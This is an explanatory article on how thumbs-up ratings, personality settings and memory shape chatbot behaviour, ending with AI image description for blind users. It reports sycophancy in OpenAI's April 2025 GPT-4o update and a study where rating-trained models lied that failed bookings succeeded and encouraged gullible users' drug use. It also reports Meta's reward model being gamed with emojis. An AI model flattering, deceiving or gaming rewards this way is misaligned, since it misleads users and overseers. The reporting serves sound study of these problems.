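A chatbot user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down may affect the answers everyone gets later, because companies can train their models on the ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI added ChatGPT users' ratings to the training of its model GPT-4o, along with several other changes. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

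OpenAI published two accounts in the following week. In the first, the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained how it trained the model and why it decided to release it.

### How a click changes a model

OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large amount of data and trains it further on examples of good replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, the training system scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write replies like the high-scoring ones. OpenAI combines several kinds of score, called reward signals, for whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

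The model writes new replies during training, and no user has rated those. One solution is to train a second model to predict what users would click. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta did this for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The second model learns from real conversations in which some users gave a thumbs-up. It can then estimate the probability of a thumbs-up for any new reply, and that probability can serve as a score. (OpenAI's accounts don't explain how it turned clicks into a signal.)

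The effect depends on how much weight the new signal gets. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model writes one candid reply and one flattering one:

| | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Predicted thumbs-up | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Total, with 20% of the weight on thumbs | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Total, with 40% of the weight on thumbs | 0.68 | 0.72 |

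The candid reply has the higher combined score until the thumbs signal gets more than a third of the weight. Above that, training makes flattery more likely, even though the candid reply still scores higher on the main signal.

Five months before the incident, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on user ratings can teach a model to deceive users. They trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed. Users tended to give a bad rating when told about the error, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through.

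In another setting, users asked for help with problems such as drug use. The chatbot learned to encourage such habits in users whose descriptions suggested they were gullible, while behaving normally with the rest. This happened even when gullible users made up only 2% of the total. The trained models often did no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The researchers designed some of the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments show what training on ratings can produce, but not how likely that is with real users.

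### What went wrong in the April update

OpenAI separately tests the many small changes that it combines in a GPT-4o update. This update included the thumbs signal, changes to how the model used its memory of the user, and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company also says that ratings can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the problem, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

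This was an early assessment, and OpenAI has not reported testing the same update without the thumbs signal. The ratings are a likely cause of the flattery, but nobody outside the company can tell how much they contributed.

Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions. The safety tests mostly concerned malicious users. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

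OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with other people's. These users seemed to like it. But OpenAI was judging the model partly by thumbs-up clicks, which its training had just rewarded. A model trained this way should get more clicks even if its answers are no better.

The best warning came from staff who chatted with the model before release. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh this vague complaint against good numbers, and it released the update because users had liked it.

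OpenAI began releasing the model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong. The model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Late that night, OpenAI quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

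OpenAI then promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even if the only evidence is staff impressions and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates and their known limitations.

The first of these promises deals most directly with what went wrong in April, but it may be hard to keep because the next complaint could be just as vague and the numbers just as good. OpenAI also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight in training. That should help when users discover that they got bad advice, but users who never find out may stay satisfied.

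### Why ratings mislead

Nie and colleagues tried to improve Meta's characters using several kinds of user behaviour, including thumbs, "love" reactions and whether the user replied within ten minutes. They found that people often rate the final answer but not a clarifying question. A model that predicts thumbs-ups therefore gives low scores to questions, however useful they are.

Suppose 100 people make unclear requests. One version of a chatbot asks each person a clarifying question before answering, and gets 80 answers right. Another answers immediately and gets 60 right. Users give a thumbs-up to one in five right answers and rate nothing else.

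| | Asks first | Answers immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 60 |
| Thumbs-ups | 16 | 12 |
| Replies | 200 | 100 |
| Thumbs-ups per 100 replies | 8 | 12 |

If a company switched to the second version, its approval per reply would rise by half, but 20 more people in every 100 would get a wrong answer.

Counting thumbs-ups per conversation would solve the problem in this example, but others would remain. Nie and colleagues found that users typically give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when they and the chatbot are saying things like "thank you" and "have a good night". The prediction model can learn to associate pleasantries with approval, and training then makes the chatbot produce more of them. If a warmer goodbye raised thumbs-ups from 5 in 100 conversations to 7, the approval rate would rise by 40% even if the answers were no better.

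The share of good ratings also differs between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images, so the prediction model can partly infer the rating from the kind of conversation without assessing the reply. It can also score a reply higher because of satisfaction the user expressed earlier in the conversation. Nie and colleagues don't give figures for any of these biases, so it is unclear which matters most.

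More worryingly, users can also give high ratings to conversations that might harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system to look for signs that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. In some conversations, for example, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. Severe cases of the most common type, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations studied. But among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. The ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and the study mostly measures the potential for harm rather than actual harm. Even so, a company that trained on these ratings without checking them would reward some of the conversations it should most want to prevent.

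### What Meta does with ratings

Meta's characters get most of their training signal from trained annotators, who compare two replies and choose the more engaging one. A reward model learns to predict those choices. This signal can fail too, as Meta discovered with version 12 of its chat model. On real users' conversations, the reward model scored version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, when 50% to 65% was normal. On internal test conversations, it did so only 43.7% of the time.

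In a week-long A/B test, people used the characters about as often as before, but those who used them at all used them 2.9% less. The new version had learned to score higher with the reward model, partly by using far more emojis, but it was no more engaging for people. Meta now treats a figure above 65% as a warning and aims for about 60%.

After that failure, Nie and colleagues decided against using predicted thumbs-ups as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Meta uses them only to help rank candidate replies. A model writes several replies to each prompt, and the best becomes a training example if its score is high enough. This is safer because the new model learns from replies that have already been written, whereas in reinforcement learning the model can keep moving towards whatever the score overvalues. Ratings still influence the characters, but less strongly.

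Meta's A/B test caught the problem with version 12 because it measured how much people chatted, which Meta wanted to increase. A character that kept lonely people talking by flattering them could pass the same test. A company that wants its chatbot to give good advice can copy Meta's cautious use of ratings but needs a different measure of success.

### What users know that models miss

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that a company would lose useful information if it responded to unreliable user ratings by having another AI model judge the replies instead.

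The researchers took 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming and maths, with good answers from a strong model. Another model made four faulty versions of each answer, 2,000 in all, by planting errors such as swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail. They then asked two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, to improve the faulty answers with different amounts of simulated feedback.

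| Feedback | Errors fixed by the larger model | Errors fixed by the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| There is a problem | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

(The paper's text gives lower figures for the smaller model, 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with it, but the gain is similar.)

The feedback in the second row is the closest to a thumbs-down, and it improved the larger model's score by only 3.4 points. Telling the model how to fix the error helped almost three times as much, unsurprisingly, because that feedback contained the solution. This is a good reason for product teams to let people explain what was wrong, as eBay's form does, as well as counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

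The researchers also used 1,000 examples from real conversations in which users had complained about or corrected an answer. They left out feedback that reflected only one person's preferences, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. With the feedback, the larger model resolved 89% of the problems, up from 70%, and the smaller one resolved 53%, up from 26%.

They then asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge the revisions. When only the revision that used feedback had fixed the problem, the judge should always have chosen it. For the larger model's revisions, it did so in 54.6% of the cases with planted errors and 34% of those from real conversations. In the rest, it chose the other revision or declared a tie. It therefore missed many corrections that users had prompted, and the researchers found that it tended to favour changes in style.

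The results from real conversations are less certain than those from planted errors. An AI judge decided whether each revision had solved the problem, and the researchers compared some of its decisions with a person's. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.81 for planted errors but 0.24 for real conversations. The experiments tested feedback given while a model was revising an answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect similar benefits from training on feedback, but didn't test this.

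"Can not detect" also overstates the results, because the larger model fixed most of the planted errors without help. The evidence supports the narrower claim that users notice some errors that a model misses both when it revises an answer and when it judges one. OpenAI would therefore have lost useful information by ignoring its users altogether.

### Do people notice flattery?

Users can report sycophancy only if they recognise it. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 beginner students to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a sycophantic chatbot and the other with a less sycophantic one. The sycophantic chatbot tended to confirm the students' misconceptions, while the other corrected them.

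The students achieved an average of 4.8% of the possible improvement with the sycophantic chatbot, which was indistinguishable from none, and 49.3% with the other. Yet they rated the two about equally for helpfulness and reliability, and 17 of the 24 didn't notice the sycophancy. One student blamed their poor result on having asked bad questions.

The experiment probably exaggerates the harm from an ordinary chatbot. The researchers had instructed the first chatbot to be sycophantic and encouraged students to state their own theories, which gave it something to agree with. Both chatbots also got help from a model that knew the solutions, so the second was unusually good at spotting mistakes. Still, a tenfold difference in results hardly affected the ratings, which is a warning for anyone who relies on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

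People may rate a more accurate assistant lower. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions, from "objective" to strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the objective version ended up right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. But when 200 people each discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions, average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the objective version and 4.41 for the one without special instructions.

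The discussions were about opinions, so this doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. People may have disliked the objective version's manner. In a second study, 198 people wrote emails with feedback from one of the versions, and there was no detectable difference in the quality of the final emails between versions.

Sycophantic advice can also be better than no advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions from 30 types of task, such as investing money or forecasting share prices. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, which gave 63% more arguments for their initial view than against it. Among participants who had leaned in opposite directions, those who used the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't. Most of the 249 researchers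 they surveyed had expected the chatbot to push people further apart. On tasks with a right answer, the chatbot made people slightly more accurate.

People apparently picked up useful facts despite the slant. A more sycophantic version of the chatbot reduced this benefit, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. Naveed and Fain similarly found that their sycophantic versions got no better ratings than the ordinary model. Because users don't always reward extra flattery, training on ratings is less likely to keep increasing it. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared 102 other models and found no trend towards greater sycophancy.

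That is reassuring, but OpenAI's users seemed to like the April update. The difference may be that the experimenters simply told their chatbots to agree more, whereas training on ratings selects the kinds of flattery that people enjoy.

Some users notice when ChatGPT flatters them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. People described proposing bad business ideas to see whether the chatbot would object, asking a rival chatbot the same question, and pretending to be somebody else. Others welcomed the affirmation, especially if they were isolated or dealing with trauma. People who discuss sycophancy online have usually noticed it already, so the posts can't show how many users never do.

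Even users who notice the flattery may not be able to stop it. One student in Bo and colleagues' study had changed ChatGPT's custom instructions to put honesty before validation, and said it didn't work.

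## Personality and memory settings in ChatGPT

The custom instructions that student changed are one of several ways to adjust ChatGPT. Users can also choose a style such as Friendly or Professional, turn warmth and emojis up or down, and let ChatGPT remember facts from earlier conversations. These settings only affect replies to the person who chose them, unlike ratings, which can change the model for everyone. The model receives the settings as extra information alongside the user's request, so it needs a way to resolve conflicts between them.

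### Which instruction prevails

OpenAI sets out the order in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. It published the current version on 29 October 2026, with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* to explain the changes. The Model Spec has five levels of authority:

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
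| Root | OpenAI's fundamental rules | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI's messages to the model | Neither developers nor users |
| Developer | The company building a product on the model | OpenAI |
| User | The person using it, and defaults such as truthfulness | The user, by saying so explicitly |
| Guideline | Defaults such as tone | Anyone, even by implication |

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old one and found this order essentially unchanged.

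Custom instructions and style settings are best treated as standing instructions from the user, while a memory is only evidence of what the user might want. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German technology site, explains that a preference the model inferred from context must never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. The model also shouldn't treat a one-off request as a permanent preference.

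Suppose Nadia's employer has built a writing assistant on an OpenAI model, with the same settings as ChatGPT. She asks it for a formal email telling her colleagues she will be away on Thursday morning.

| Layer | What it contains | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rules | Limits on dangerous or illegal help | Nothing in this request conflicts with them |
| Developer's instructions | End every email with a confidentiality notice | The notice appears |
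| Custom instructions | Use British spelling | The email uses it |
| Style settings | Warm, with more emojis | They give way to "formal" |
| Stored memory | Nadia is pregnant and has a scan on Thursday | The email doesn't mention it |
| Current request | A formal email about Thursday | It sets the content and tone |

If Nadia asked the assistant to leave out the confidentiality notice, it would still follow the employer's instruction to include it. Her request overrides her own style settings because it is more recent and more specific.

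The pregnancy detail is adapted from an example in the Spec. The model may use a private fact when replying to the person who shared it, but a message to other people is a different setting. The assistant could announce Nadia's pregnancy if she explicitly asked it to.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the model should generally roast a user who asks for it, because the default against abuse has little authority, but should refuse to help a user make a bomb, whatever their settings.

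The Model Spec describes how OpenAI's models are meant to behave. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", partly because training lags behind the document and can teach them things OpenAI didn't intend.

### How the settings developed

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, the model that had flattered users after an April update. It also introduced four optional personalities that day (Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd), according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. Many users wanted GPT-4o back, and five days later OpenAI had returned it to the menu for paying customers.

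On 15 August, OpenAI made GPT-5's default manner warmer by adding small acknowledgements such as "Good question", because users had found it too reserved. OpenAI said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy, but its note gives no figures. The note also defines sycophancy as excessive flattery, which leaves out cases where a model endorses a user's mistake without flattering them.

In November, OpenAI replaced the personalities with a longer list of styles, including Friendly, Efficient, Professional, Candid and Quirky. It also began applying changes in settings to existing conversations, not just new ones. On 19 December it added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists, so a user could ask for a warmer manner without also asking for emojis. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) reports that each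 control could be set to more, less or default, and that some users had complained about the tone of the new GPT-5.2.

OpenAI can also remove options, as it did in March 2026 when it dropped the Nerdy style and moved the people using it to the default. In July it raised the limit on custom instructions for most paid plans from 1,500 to 5,000 characters, or about two pages of text.

OpenAI also still changes ChatGPT's default manner. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records an update on 29 October 2026 that made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people on the Free and Go plans. The main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers didn't change. Most people probably never open the settings menu, so an update like this may affect more conversations than all the style controls combined.

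### Why some users wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date. OpenAI (2026) said it had brought the model back the previous August because some subscribers needed time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It said newer models had better personalities and more settings, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and retiring old models let it concentrate on the models most people used.

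The 0.1% figure may understate demand for GPT-4o. Only paying customers could select the model, so if OpenAI counted all users, most of them had no way to choose it. Even 0.1% could be a lot of people. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Fortune*, 2026) estimated about 100,000 a day.

Some of them had become attached to the model. One wrote that other models could say "I love you", but "only GPT‑4o made me feel it". Others tried to recreate it on their own computers, using the version that OpenAI still offered to developers. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help isolated or neurodivergent people practise social skills, and that losing it could feel like losing a friend.

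A warmth setting was a poor substitute for these users because it changes the current model's manner, and they wanted a particular model whose habits they knew. They also objected to the newer model's safeguards, which are meant to detect signs of health problems and discourage the kind of relationship some people had formed with GPT-4o. Choosing the Friendly setting doesn't turn these safeguards off.

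OpenAI had a reasonable case for not keeping every old model forever, especially one that some people depended on emotionally, but that dependence was also a reason to give more notice. By June 2026, OpenAI said it would generally keep a model for 90 days after releasing its successor.

### Do models keep following the settings?

A setting is of little use if the model stops following it partway through a conversation. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Kenneth Li and colleagues gave chatbots instructions about how to behave and had them talk to each other. Both Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. The paper links this drift to the model paying less attention to its opening instructions as the conversation grows.

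Those models are now very old. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested ten newer ones on 3,000 pairs of a preference and a later request. For example, a user might mention that they hate flying, then ask for holiday ideas after talking about other things. Without special prompting, most of the models followed the preference less than 10% of the time after ten turns of unrelated conversation. Reminding the model to consider the user's preferences helped, but performance still got worse in long conversations.

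That test is harder than following a custom instruction, because the user mentions the preference only once and the later request doesn't refer to it. It is closer to using memory, which requires the model to recognise when an old fact is relevant. The results suggest that a product should restate the relevant preference to the model when the user makes a request, rather than rely on the earlier mention.

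OpenAI said in a November 2025 note that GPT-5.1 followed custom instructions and style preferences more reliably, but the note included no figures. Users can easily see whether ChatGPT is following an instruction to use British spelling, but "tell me when I'm wrong" is much harder to check, because users who don't know they are wrong won't notice when the model fails to correct them.

### Does memory make a model agree more?

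A model with access to a user's opinions and plans has more to agree with. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) compares models' replies with and without the user's conversation history, using two weeks of real conversations from 38 people.

The history tended to make models more likely to be overly affirmative. A condensed profile of the user, similar to a stored memory, had the largest effect, increasing this kind of sycophancy by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the effect didn't depend on information about the user, since Llama 4 Scout became 15% more sycophantic even when given an invented conversation. Models also leaned towards a user's point of view, but only when they could infer it from the history.

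The study included only 38 people, too few to give a reliable rate for the public, and the effect varied between models. Still, the result is consistent with OpenAI's finding that memory made the April 2025 problem worse in some cases. The study also suggests that deleting one opinion from a profile may not be enough, since a long history can make some models more agreeable whatever it contains.

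The current Spec is meant to deal with this. KIberblick reports that, under the Spec, users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation, and the model should answer questions about its use of context fully and accurately. But asking the model is a weak check, because its explanation may not be the real reason it gave a particular answer.

Users can make a better check by asking the same question in a temporary chat. Since August 2026, these chats don't use memory, custom instructions or plugins unless the user chooses to include them at the start. Someone who has told ChatGPT for months about their plan to open a café could ask there whether a café with those finances is likely to survive. If the answer is much less encouraging, they should ask why. (One pair of answers proves little, because a model can reply differently to the same question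 twice.)

### What users can see, edit and delete

In May 2026, OpenAI added a Sources icon below personalised replies. It shows relevant saved memories, past chats and custom instructions and, for some subscribers, files and emails. Users can correct an item, delete it or mark it as irrelevant. OpenAI warns that the list may not include everything that shaped a reply.

ChatGPT now updates its memories automatically. This keeps them current without any work from the user, but ChatGPT can also store things the user never asked it to. Users can read its memories on a summary page, and change them by typing into a box or by highlighting a sentence and correcting it. They can also switch back to the older system of individual saved memories.

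Since June 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to delete the memories on the summary page and turn memory off with a single command, but their past chats remain. If they turn memory on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats. Someone who doesn't want ChatGPT to keep memories of their divorce therefore needs to delete the conversations about it as well as the memory. A clear warning beside the button would help, since people may reasonably expect "delete" to be permanent.

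It is easier to keep information separate from the start. A project can have its own memory, so conversations about a client don't affect the rest of the account. Temporary chats don't create memories, but if the user saves one, it becomes an ordinary chat that ChatGPT can draw on later.

### Does a warmer manner make a model less accurate?

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) compares five language models with versions the researchers trained to write warmer, more empathetic replies. The researchers tested both versions of each model on tasks where a wrong answer could do harm, such as giving medical advice or responding to conspiracy theories.

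The warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. They were also more likely to confirm a user's false belief, particularly when the user sounded sad. Yet they did about as well as the originals on standard benchmarks, so a company that relied on those would have missed the problem. Training models to be colder didn't cause the same loss of accuracy, which suggests that warmth was responsible rather than retraining in general.

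In the first example of joint accuracy, a loss at the lower end of that range would reduce the model's accuracy from 90% to 80% and the pair's from 87.5% to 80%. The pair's accuracy could fall further if the model's warmth also made the person less inclined to check its answers.

However, choosing "more warm" in ChatGPT doesn't retrain the model. OpenAI has adjusted the default personality through the system prompt, and the warmth setting probably works similarly, by adding an instruction. The model's underlying knowledge stays the same, so the loss could be much smaller than in the experiment, or zero.

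Instructions can still do harm. In Naveed and Fain's experiments, instructions alone made a model give in to a user who insisted on a wrong answer. But those instructions told the model to be sycophantic, which is different from telling it to be kind. A kind model can still correct a user, just as a good doctor can be gentle with a frightened patient and still give the right diagnosis.

OpenAI could measure the effect of its own warmth setting fairly easily. It could ask ChatGPT the same few thousand questions with warmth set to less, default and more, and have simulated users express a mistaken belief in half of them. Some of those users should also sound upset, since that is when the trained models did worst.

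### How much should users be able to change?

One argument for letting users customise ChatGPT is that they want different things from it. One writer may want blunt criticism of a first draft that would make another give up, and OpenAI doesn't want to decide between them. It also argues that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be making moral decisions for a very large number of people. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI therefore promised users as much freedom to customise the product as was safe and feasible.

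The argument for fixed limits is simplest when someone other than the user could get hurt. A person who asks for help with a bomb endangers people who haven't agreed to the risk. OpenAI says it reserves its hard rules mainly for catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, illegal acts and attempts to undermine the chain of command. It adds protections for users under 18, and parents who link their account to a teenager's can turn off memory for the teenager.

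A user's choice is harder to judge when it could harm only the user. The current Spec gives the example of somebody who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point out the possible regret and help the person reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as the person's decision. Mowshowitz sums up the policy as warning people that they are being idiots and then letting them be idiots. He also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

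That policy respects users' choices only if they know what they are choosing. Users who ask for a one-sided pep talk know that it will be one-sided, but those who turn up the warmth have no reason to expect more mistakes. OpenAI similarly lets tone adapt to hints about what the user likes, but holds that ChatGPT should depart from the truth only when explicitly instructed to.

People who want users to choose ChatGPT's personality freely and people who want limits on that choice should be able to agree that a style setting mustn't make answers less accurate. If OpenAI's tests showed that the warmest setting caused more errors, the company could fix the setting, limit how warm it gets, or show the error rate beside it. Showing the rate would preserve the most choice but protect people least, because many would choose the setting without reading the number.

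## Image description for blind users and speech recognition for impaired speech

A blind person who asks an app what is in a photograph can't easily check the answer, because they can't see the photograph. Someone whose speech is slurred after a stroke may find that a voice assistant doesn't recognise what they say.

### How an app describes a photograph

Be My Eyes began by connecting blind people to sighted volunteers through a phone's camera. It later added Be My AI, which sends a photograph to one of OpenAI's models instead of to a volunteer. The model converts the image into numbers that represent its parts, processes them together with a written instruction, and writes a description a word or part of a word at a time. The phone's screen reader speaks the description, and the user can ask follow-up questions.

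The instruction affects what the user hears. For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues built a similar app called VisionPal. They instructed the model, GPT-4o, to describe each photograph in one sentence and leave out anything obvious to a blind person. With each follow-up question, the app sent the model the photograph again, along with the conversation so far.

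A model that generates likely words can add plausible details that aren't in the image. *Misfitting With AI* (2024), by Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, reports that one interviewee used Be My AI in a familiar bar and got a description that included brands the bar didn't sell. The interviewee guessed that the model's logic was "if there's a tequila, there must be another tequila next to it".

The user also has to take the photograph, which is hard without seeing the screen. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 1,859 photographs that blind people had taken of household products. Sighted reviewers could identify the product in every photograph.

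| Products identified correctly | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 | Molmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photographs | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Photographs with any fault | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Photographs with several faults | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

The main faults in the photos were blur, bad framing and rotation. A description counted as right only if it gave the correct product, brand and variety, so a model that called kidney beans "beans" got no credit. This standard is strict, but the variety can matter a lot. An app told one person in the researchers' survey, whose husband is very allergic to peaches, that a can of pears contained peaches. If the app had instead mistaken peaches for pears, it could have made him ill.

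Blind users make image descriptions less accurate when they hold the camera badly, much as people in the Oxford trial made a chatbot less accurate by leaving out symptoms. They can't be expected to notice that a photo of a label is blurred, because they can't see it.

### What people asked next

Twenty blind and low-vision people used VisionPal a total of 551 times over two weeks in late 2024. Its first description, a single sentence, contained nothing invented in 91.8% of cases, though a description that short leaves little room for mistakes. It did much worse on follow-up questions. Of its responses to the 549 that could be answered from the photograph, 22.2% were partly or wholly false and another 10.8% were refusals.

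For questions about text and graphics, 34.6% of the answers contained something false. Errors such as a medicine dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg were hard to notice. The model was also inconsistent in what it refused, sometimes declining to read out names and addresses in letters but reading one participant a whole letter about their salary.

Participants nevertheless rated the information 3.76 out of 5 for trustworthiness. Low ratings typically came from people who had found a mistake by acting on the answer or asking somebody sighted. When one participant asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mould, the model answered no, but a friend standing nearby could see the mould. Without the friend, that answer might have got a good rating, so the average probably includes ratings of answers whose errors nobody noticed.

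People also seem to check text that an app reads to them less than its other output. In *Say It My Way* (2026), blind participants verified this text less often than the app's descriptions or its directions to an object. One participant trusted the app to read the text on packages because "the app would not invent information".

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old models, and newer ones probably misread fewer labels, but a rare error can still fool people. *NaviNote* (2026), a paper on a navigation aid for blind people, reports one case in 605 in which the system made something up and the participant believed it. The made-up claim was about who a statue depicted, so believing it did no harm.

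### Ways to check without looking

The most obvious check is to take another photograph, which gives the model new evidence and can fix an error caused by blur or a missing corner. Most of the 86 people in Garg and colleagues' survey needed two or three photographs to identify a product, and nearly half said the whole process took two to four minutes. Be My AI can suggest a retake or a call to a volunteer, but some respondents complained that it didn't explain how to improve the picture. Without that explanation, suggesting a retake is little help to someone who has been blind since birth and has never learned how photographs work.

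A follow-up question is quicker, and good for getting a detail that the description left out. It is a weak check on the description, because the answer comes from the same model using the same photograph, and the model may also agree with whatever the user suggests. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025) describes eight blind or visually impaired people using ChatGPT with live video, and lists sycophancy among the causes of confusion and distrust.

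A second app may run on a different model that makes different mistakes, but a disagreement doesn't show which app is right. One of the 26 people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed photographed a room with two apps and couldn't tell whether it contained a clock or a hat. A barcode is better evidence because the app looks up the product instead of guessing from its appearance. A participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) scans a can's barcode first and, if it is for beans, checks whether the AI also describes beans.

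At home, blind users can often check what an object is by touch or sound. One of Alharbi's interviewees can tell beans from tomatoes by shaking the can. Another heard a package described as possibly an ice pop, but could feel corn on the cob through the wrapping. These checks depend on the user already knowing the object, and they can't reveal printed information such as the dose on a bottle of pills.

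Sighted people can check almost anything, but asking them takes time and means giving up some privacy. In the survey, 53.5% of respondents leaned towards human help when safety mattered most, while 55.8% would mostly use AI alone when personal privacy mattered most. More than half said they rarely or never asked a sighted person to verify a product description. Over 45% relied mainly on AI to read medicine labels, although several of the apps carry warnings against this.

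Blind users can sometimes tell from their own knowledge that a description is wrong. An app told a Cambodian interviewee that there was an animal on their T-shirt. They knew they owned no such shirt, and that the picture was of an Apsara, a female figure from Cambodian dance. They could reject the description but had no good way to correct it. Participants in Alharbi and colleagues' study wanted to challenge results and refine them through direct feedback. This would also help the developer, whose testers may never have photographed a shirt like this one.

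### Captions that admit doubt

People often explain away a wrong description instead of rejecting it. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues asked six blind Twitter users to go through 14 tweets with computer-written captions. Four captions were completely wrong, and the researchers had warned participants that this could happen.

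Hillary Clinton once tweeted that some people think our best days are behind us. The attached photograph showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick. One participant made sense of the tweet and caption together by imagining an older man on the skateboard. She had said that she trusted captions only about half the time and asked her daughter before sharing a picture, but she thought she would probably have shared this one.

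The researchers then tested different wordings on 100 blind and visually impaired people, who each judged ten captioned tweets. Some wordings emphasised the chance that the caption was right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat") and others the chance that it was wrong ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's a cat"). Half the versions used words such as "pretty sure" instead of numbers, which made no significant difference.

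When the caption didn't fit the tweet, stressing doubt lowered trust from 2.0 to 1.8 on a three-point scale, and lowered people's rating of how well the caption helped them understand the image from 3.8 to 3.4 out of 5. When the caption did fit, stressing doubt raised that rating from 3.8 to 4.0. So the wording made people more sceptical mostly of captions that didn't fit, which a general warning had failed to do in the interviews.

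The effect of wording on trust is small, and the wordings weren't always equivalent. For the least certain captions, "I'm only sort of confident" became "I have absolutely no idea but my best guess is", which expresses far more doubt and may account for some of the effect. The captioning software also identified an alligator crossing a golf course as a horse, with 98% confidence. Rewording that as a 2% chance of error would still reassure people about a wrong caption.

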